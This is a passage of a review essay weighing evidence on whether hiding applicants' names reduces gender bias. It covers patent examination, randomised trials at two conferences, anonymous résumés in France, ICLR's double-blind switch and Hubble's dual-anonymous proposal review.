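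*An Empirical Study of Patent Grant Rates* (Schuster, Davis and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in 3.9 million applications. Women with clearly feminine names were significantly less likely to get a patent than women with androgynous names. But inventors from racial minorities did no better if their names sounded white or racially neutral.

In *Race and Gender in the USPTO*, Black (2020) cites the same study as finding that women were 62% as likely as men to get a patent. This figure may be an odds ratio misread as a ratio of probabilities. If men succeed 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.62 gives women a success rate of about 48%, and this 12-point gap is close to the unadjusted gap that Jensen and colleagues found.

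Both studies support hiding names, since women fared better when only the text could reveal their gender. The rare-name result also suggests a limit on the bias against women from gender cues in the text. If nothing else favoured women with rare names, that bias and any differences between the applicants themselves could together account for no more than the 2.8% gap.

### Why the name comparisons are not proof

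These names were not assigned at random. A rare name in the United States often belongs to an immigrant, and women who emigrate to work as engineers may differ from other female inventors more than immigrant men differ from other male inventors. Jensen and colleagues adjusted for the effect of rare names in general, but they had to assume that any link between a rare name and an invention's quality was the same for women and men.

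Wrong gender labels could also produce part of the pattern. If a tenth of inventors are women, an inventor whose name is 95% female in the general population has only about a two-thirds chance of being a woman. The worst case is that every rare name counted as female is that close to the cutoff, and a true gap of 8.2% would then be measured as about 5.5%. That is still well above 2.8%, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the whole difference unless the name databases are much less reliable for rare names.

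The problem is more serious for androgynous names. If 70% of people with a given name are women, only about one in five inventors with that name would be women. The patent office does not record gender, so Schuster and colleagues inferred it by comparing names with databases. Many of the people they counted as women with androgynous names may therefore have been men. Because men have a higher success rate, such errors would make androgynous names look like an advantage. "We don't have definite evidence that implicit biases are at work here," Schuster said in WIA Report's *Study Led by Scholar at the University of Georgia Finds Gender Gap* (2020), although he was confident that some bias was entering the process.

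Getting a patent also depends on whether the applicant continues after an early rejection. Aneja, Reshef and Subramani found in *Attrition and the Gender Innovation Gap* that women were 3.3 to 7.3 percentage points less likely than men to do so, which accounted for more than half of the overall gap. Hiding names would do little about this unless biased examiners were also writing more discouraging letters to women.

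In *Are Patent Examiners Gender Neutral?*, Avivi (2024) avoided this problem by studying only the examiner's first decision. Avivi used a version of BERT trained on patents to turn each application into a list of numbers, then compared applications with similar content. On average, mixed-gender teams did as well as all-male ones. They were 0.8 percentage points less likely to succeed at this stage between 2001 and 2003, but the gap had closed by 2005.

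Individual examiners still differed. Those who had joined the office long ago tended to favour all-male teams, while newer ones favoured mixed teams. The standard deviation of this bias across examiners was 2.3 percentage points, more than a quarter of the average first-round approval rate for all-male teams. If Avivi is right, hiding names would not greatly change women's average success at this stage, but an inventor's chances would depend less on which examiner got the file.

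These results are weaker evidence against bias that works through the text. If an examiner marks down an application because the word "bra" suggests a female inventor, a comparison of applications with the same content can't detect the bias, since they all mention a bra. Avivi also compared mixed teams with all-male ones, so the results may not apply to women who invent alone.

Examiners' workload may also matter. Gavrilova-Zoutman and Juranek found in *Female Inventors* that women's applications were less likely to succeed when the examiner had a heavy workload, as one would expect if busy people rely more on stereotypes. Unlike in the Gates programme, the gap did not depend on the examiner's gender.

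### Hiding an inventor's name in practice

Jensen and colleagues suggest listing only the initials of inventors' first names and having examiners and applicants communicate through an anonymous platform. Black points out that this would leave gaps, because inventors who file without a lawyer deal with the examiner directly and any inventor may attend an interview. Interviews seldom take place before the first rejection, so anonymity could at least cover the first decision.

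Keeping inventors anonymous after the first decision might do some harm. In the patent office's own trial, more contact with examiners raised women's chances of getting a patent by more than men's, at least among people without lawyers. An office could hide names until the first decision and then offer that contact, but any bias the names trigger could still affect the later stages.

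## Trials of review with and without names

The most direct way to test whether hiding names helps women is to show the names to some reviewers, hide them from others and compare the scores. The submissions keep any clues to gender in their text, so the comparison measures the effect of anonymity in practice.

### A randomised trial at a neuroscience conference

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, ran such a trial at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational neuroscience. In late 2019, Uchida randomly divided 245 reviewers into a group that saw authors' names and a group that did not, and assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers from each group. Reviewers read a submission's title, 300-word description and two-page summary, then scored it from 1 to 10. The conference used these scores to choose its papers. Authors and reviewers knew that the conference was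 using both kinds of review, but not that they were part of an experiment.

Reviewers who saw names judged the same papers as reviewers who didn't, so differences in topic or quality can't explain a change in the gap between women and men. Women submitted 23% of the papers and led the research groups behind 17%.

| Gap in average score | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Men ahead of women, by who submitted the paper | 0.22 | 0.09 |
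| Men ahead of women, by who led the research group | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Senior researchers ahead of students | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Top-20 institutions ahead of lower-ranked ones | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Hiding names more than halved the gap between women and men who submitted papers, but slightly widened the gap between female and male group leaders. Neither change was statistically significant. The clearest change was for students, but it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after Uchida corrected for testing four traits (p = 0.07). The p-values for the two gender gaps were 0.19 and 0.77.

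Uchida also calculated which papers the conference would have accepted using only the named scores or only the anonymous ones, keeping its actual acceptance rate of 61%. Women who submitted papers would have been 9 percentage points less likely to be accepted than comparable men with named scores, and 3 points less likely with anonymous scores. The standard error of this 6-point improvement is about 5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 4-point loss for women to a 16-point gain. For female group leaders, the estimate is a 2-point loss, with an even wider margin of error.

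The trial's results are therefore consistent with either a large benefit to women or none. Reliably detecting a 5-point improvement with this design would require roughly 5,000 papers, about eight times as many as Uchida had.

Some reviewers may have known who wrote the anonymised papers. But the results were similar when Uchida left out papers that were already online, or reviews in which the reviewer had correctly guessed an author.

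### Whether anonymous reviewers chose worse papers

A common objection to anonymity is that reviewers can learn something useful from a name, such as whether the author has done good work before. Uchida tested this by looking up every submission five years later. By then, 71% had at least one citation and 55% were in print.

Anonymous and named scores predicted citations equally well. A paper that ranked 10 percentile places higher in the scores ranked 2.6 places higher in citations on average, whether or not the reviewers had seen the names. When publication was weighted by the journal's impact, the paper ranked 2.2 places higher for anonymous scores and 1.8 for named ones. Uchida could generally rule out a loss of more than 5 citations per accepted paper from hiding names. That is small compared with the variation between papers, but it is about a fifth of the average paper's 26 citations,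 so a modest loss of quality remains possible.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Women's submissions had 17 citations on average, and men's had 28. If scientists cite women less than their work deserves, a review method that accepts more women will look worse on this measure than it is. Acceptance itself could also have increased a paper's citations, but Uchida found no significant jump in citations between papers just below and just above the cutoff.

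Names can mislead reviewers as well as inform them, so reviewers can lose this information without choosing worse papers. In a second experiment at the same conference in 2024, Uchida asked reviewers to predict how often each paper would be cited, whether it would be published, and how engaging the talk would be. The results suggest that reviewers who saw names had marked students down partly because they underestimated the papers and partly because they expected worse talks. Beliefs about quality did not explain their preference for top institutions. Hiding names removes such errors and preferences along with any useful clues, and Uchida's VoxEU column *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) suggests that the two effects can cancel out.

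### A second conference with mixed results for women

Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, also had the same submissions reviewed with and without names. They used 530 proposals for talks at the 2018 meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, each a 600-word abstract. They randomly assigned 113 reviewers to see authors' names or not, and every abstract got at least three reviews of each kind. The conference had room for 108 talks.

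Male first authors got slightly higher ratings than female first authors under both systems, and their lead was larger when names were hidden. But hiding names also lowered the ratings of papers with a larger share of male authors. Anonymity therefore appears to have hurt female first authors while helping teams with more women.

The estimated harm to female first authors depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison. An online appendix, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, gives several versions of the comparison. The table shows how much higher male first authors scored than female first authors, in standard deviations of the ratings.

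| What the comparison allows for | Men's lead, names shown | Change when names were hidden (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else about the authors | 0.09 | +0.08 (−0.04 to +0.20) |
| Other characteristics, including the share of men among co-authors | 0.14 | +0.10 (−0.04 to +0.24) |
| Other characteristics, including the share of men among all authors | 0.17 | +0.23 (+0.04 to +0.41) |

Only the last version shows a clear change, and it counts the first author twice. If a man replaces a woman as first author, the share of men among all authors also rises, and the two measures affect the rating in opposite directions. Each effect can then look large even if the combined effect is small. Pleskac and colleagues recognised this problem and ran the second version to avoid it. They also report that, in a conventional analysis, anonymity had no significant effect on the gender gap after a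 correction for multiple tests.

UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), a news notice, reports that women scored slightly worse under anonymous review, but selecting papers by anonymous ratings would have accepted more papers with a woman as first author. Of the 108 papers with the highest ratings, 39 were in this group under anonymous review, compared with 35 under named review. Women were first authors of 46% of the submissions, so they would have been under-represented either way. The trial is best read as showing no dependable effect on women in either direction.

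If the harm to female first authors were real, it might be because reviewers who see names make allowances for some authors. An earlier abstract of the study raises the possibility that anonymity stops reviewers from considering that a submission comes from an under-represented group.

Hiding names did not make the ratings less useful. Anonymous and named ratings predicted eventual publication about equally well. When the researchers used both in one model, the anonymous ratings had the larger coefficient (0.37 against 0.18), but the margins of error overlapped widely. Neither set of ratings predicted how good the talks were, but that test covered only accepted proposals, whose ratings varied less than those of the whole pool.

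Who reviewed a submission mattered more than whether they saw the authors' names. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same with and without names. In Uchida's trial, choosing papers by anonymous scores instead of named ones would have replaced 30% of those admitted. Individual reviewers' quirks accounted for about 25 of those 30 percentage points, so much of the turnover would also have happened if one set of named reviewers had replaced another. In INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), Pleskac suggests accepting this randomness and holding a lottery among the best submissions.

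### Anonymous résumés in France

Anonymity can also harm the candidates it is meant to protect. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a trial by the French public employment service. Firms chose whether to take part, and the service randomly sent participating firms either anonymous résumés or ones with names. Firms that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

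This finding concerns minority status, and most women in France do not belong to a minority, so it doesn't show whether women as a whole gained or lost. It is still relevant because the reasons for it could apply to women too.

Part of the explanation is which firms took part. An employer that volunteers for a trial against discrimination may already treat minority candidates well, or even favour them. If it favours them, hiding names removes that advantage. The employers most likely to discriminate don't volunteer.

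Behaghel and colleagues also argue that recruiters who can see that a candidate belongs to a minority may give less weight to weak points in the résumé. Similarly, a recruiter who sees a woman's name may attribute a career gap to parental leave, but treat the same gap as a warning sign on an anonymous résumé. The French result can't show whether recruiters do this for women.

There is some direct evidence that hiding names can remove an advantage for women. *Anonymous job applications in Europe* describes a small randomised trial at an economic research institute hiring postdoctoral researchers. Women were more likely than men to be invited to interview when applications were standard, but not when they were anonymous. But the same survey describes a larger programme in which anonymity improved the chances of both women and migrants at the first stage, and women went on to receive more job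 offers. The effect of anonymity evidently depends on which group the employer favoured before.

### A machine-learning conference before and after

When an organisation hides names from everyone at once, researchers can only compare the years before and after. Manzoor and Shah (2020), in *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text*, did this for ICLR, a machine-learning conference that switched to anonymous review in 2018. They compared papers written only by men with papers that had at least one author reviewers would probably not assume was a man. The second group made up about a quarter of submissions.

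Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much the gap between two groups changes when the policy does:

effect = (gap after the switch) − (gap before the switch)

A general change, such as harsher reviewers in 2018, affects both groups and cancels out. But the estimated effect of anonymity wrongly includes anything else that changed the gap between those two years, such as stronger papers from one group.

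After the switch, papers with at least one female author gained 0.07 points on a 1-to-10 scale relative to papers by men only. The 95% interval runs from −0.24 to 0.39, so the result is not evidence of an effect. Manzoor and Shah also warn that it doesn't prove there was no bias.

The method did detect a larger change. Papers with an author in the United States or Canada had been 0.67 points ahead of other papers, and their lead fell to 0.30 after the switch, a statistically significant drop. An effect half that size would probably have gone unnoticed. The gender comparison was also blunt, because a paper by four men and one woman counted as a woman's paper, though a reviewer who saw all five names might not have seen it as one. Authors could also post their papers online during review, so the switch did not hide every name.

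The researchers also looked for bias in the wording of the reviews. They trained one classifier to predict a paper's group from a review and another to predict it from the paper's abstract. They divided the first classifier's AUC by the second's to try to account for differences in topic. The ratio fell after the switch, but its margin of error was so wide that it may not have changed at all.

### The Hubble Space Telescope

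The best-known success for anonymous review comes from astronomy. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, examined 11 rounds of applications for time on the Hubble Space Telescope and found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate than those led by women in every round. The gap in any single round could have been chance, but if neither gender had an advantage, the probability of men coming out ahead in all 11 would be 1 in 2,048. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020) gives Reid's success rates as 23% for men and 19% for women.

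The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which manages the selection, says it first tried hiding names partially. It took the lead investigator's name off the front page, then replaced first names with initials, and later listed the investigators alphabetically. According to STScI's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*, men's lead persisted despite these changes. This is a reason to be cautious about Jensen and colleagues' proposal to list only inventors' initials on patent applications. But an astronomer may well recognise a colleague from a surname, which a patent examiner could rarely do with a lone inventor.

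In 2018, the institute removed the names entirely. Women's success rate was 8.7% and men's was 8.0%, and Physics Today's *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* notes that this was the first time in 18 years of records that women had the higher rate. The round was also unusual, with a limited focus and different timing because of a delay to the James Webb Space Telescope. Only about one proposal in twelve succeeded, so a few different decisions could have reversed the order.

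Later rounds were less impressive. Donahue's *Dual Anonymous Proposal Review* presents updated figures from Reid, in which the gap is smaller than before anonymity but remains. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) gives the remaining difference as 9.3% in men's favour. This must be a relative difference, because 9.3 percentage points would exceed the overall success rate in 2018. On the same basis, the earlier rates of 23% and 19% differ by 21%, so the gap seems to have more than halved. That made it similar to the 5% to 15% gap at XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope.

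Some accounts are out of date. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) still says that anonymous review effectively removed Hubble's gender gap, citing an analysis from 2020.

Donahue also gives results for the first round of proposals for the Webb telescope. Women succeeded with 78 of 325 proposals (24.0%) and men with 160 of 627 (25.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among senior applicants, counted separately, 8 of 45 women (17.8%) and 40 of 278 men (14.4%) succeeded. At Hubble, however, women who had earned their doctorates before 2000 did no better after the change than before it, and possibly worse.

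### What else changed at the telescopes

Anonymity may not be the only reason Hubble's gap shrank. *Gender Systematics in the NRAO Proposal Review System* (2021) reports that a US radio observatory made two administrative changes in 2017, including telling its reviewers that women's proposals had been ranking lower. The observatory's gap shrank and may have reversed, although reviewers could still see the names. Hubble's reviewers in 2018 probably knew why names had been removed, and that alone might have made some of them more careful.

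The discussions changed too. Donahue reports that Hubble reviewers found the focus on the science refreshing, a benefit that doesn't require complete anonymity.

The change may also have affected who led the proposals. Before it, a team could improve its chances by naming a famous member as leader. Under anonymous review it gains nothing by doing so, and might instead name the younger researcher who did most of the work. Donahue suggests that this could explain part of the rise in successful newcomers, and proposes comparing the career stages of proposal leaders before and after the change. If younger teams include more women, this shift could also alter the gender gap even if reviewers behaved no differently. At the European Southern Observatory, the shortage of senior women accounted for some but not all of the gender gap, according to *Picture an Astronomer*.

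Randomised trials like Uchida's avoid all these problems because they send the same papers to both kinds of reviewer in the same year. But they can't measure effects on who applies. If anonymity encourages women to submit work they would otherwise have kept back, that effect will appear only under a lasting change of policy.

### Why a null result is hard to interpret

A simple model helps to explain why the trials disagree. Suppose that the content of women's and men's work would produce a gap of c points in men's favour, even if reviewers had no idea who wrote what. Reviewers who see a woman's name deduct a further b points on average. When names are hidden, a share s of that deduction survives because reviewers recognise the author or infer her gender from the text. Then:

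- Gap with names shown = c + b
- Gap with names hidden = c + s × b
- Reduction from hiding names = (1 − s) × b

The reduction is zero if s is 1, meaning reviewers penalise women just as much without names, or if b is 0, meaning there was no bias to remove. We can't tell which is the case from a trial that finds no effect.

There is good reason to think that b is sometimes close to zero. Williams's *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review* describes an experiment in which experts reviewed real grant proposals with the investigators' names changed. The rankings did not differ meaningfully by gender, so anonymity could not have helped women in that review, whether or not the experts could infer gender from the text. Manzoor and Shah also cite two earlier conference and journal studies that found no significant link between ratings and authors' gender.

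If reviewers favour women, b is negative and hiding names makes women worse off, as at the economic research institute. Reviewers' biases can also average out to near zero when some favour women and others favour men, as among the patent examiners Avivi studied.

The gap that remains under anonymous review is no easier to interpret. Uchida's estimates for the people who submitted papers are uncertain, but at face value the gap was 0.22 points with names and 0.09 without, so (1 − s) × b is 0.13. If none of the bias survived, b is 0.13 and the content of the papers accounts for the remaining 0.09. But if 34% survived, as it would if reviewers guessed gender right 67% of the time and treated every guess as fact, b is 0.20 and content accounts for only 0.02. Both explanations fit the scores equally well. The same problem affects the gap Kolev and colleagues found in the Gates Foundation's anonymous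 programme, where there were no named reviews for comparison.

A gain for women is more informative. If hiding names reduces a gap in men's favour, and nothing else has changed, then reviewers were penalising women (b is positive) and at least part of the penalty depended on seeing the name (s is less than 1). This can happen even if a classifier could still infer gender from the text, because reviewers may be worse at guessing gender than at reading it from a name, or less willing to act on a guess.

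In Uchida's trial, the gap between students and senior researchers shrank by about two-thirds, even though some reviewers could identify authors. This is the clearest example of imperfect anonymity working. The evidence that it helps women is weaker. Hubble's smaller gender gap suggests a real benefit, but without a randomised comparison, we can't separate the effect of hiding names from the effects of warning reviewers or of a change in who leads proposals.

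Future trials could measure s more directly by running a gender classifier on each submission and checking whether hiding names helps women less when their text is easier to identify as a woman's. That result would be expected if reviewers were acting on the same signal as the software. Manzoor and Shah had classifiers trained on ICLR abstracts, but they used them only to adjust for topic.
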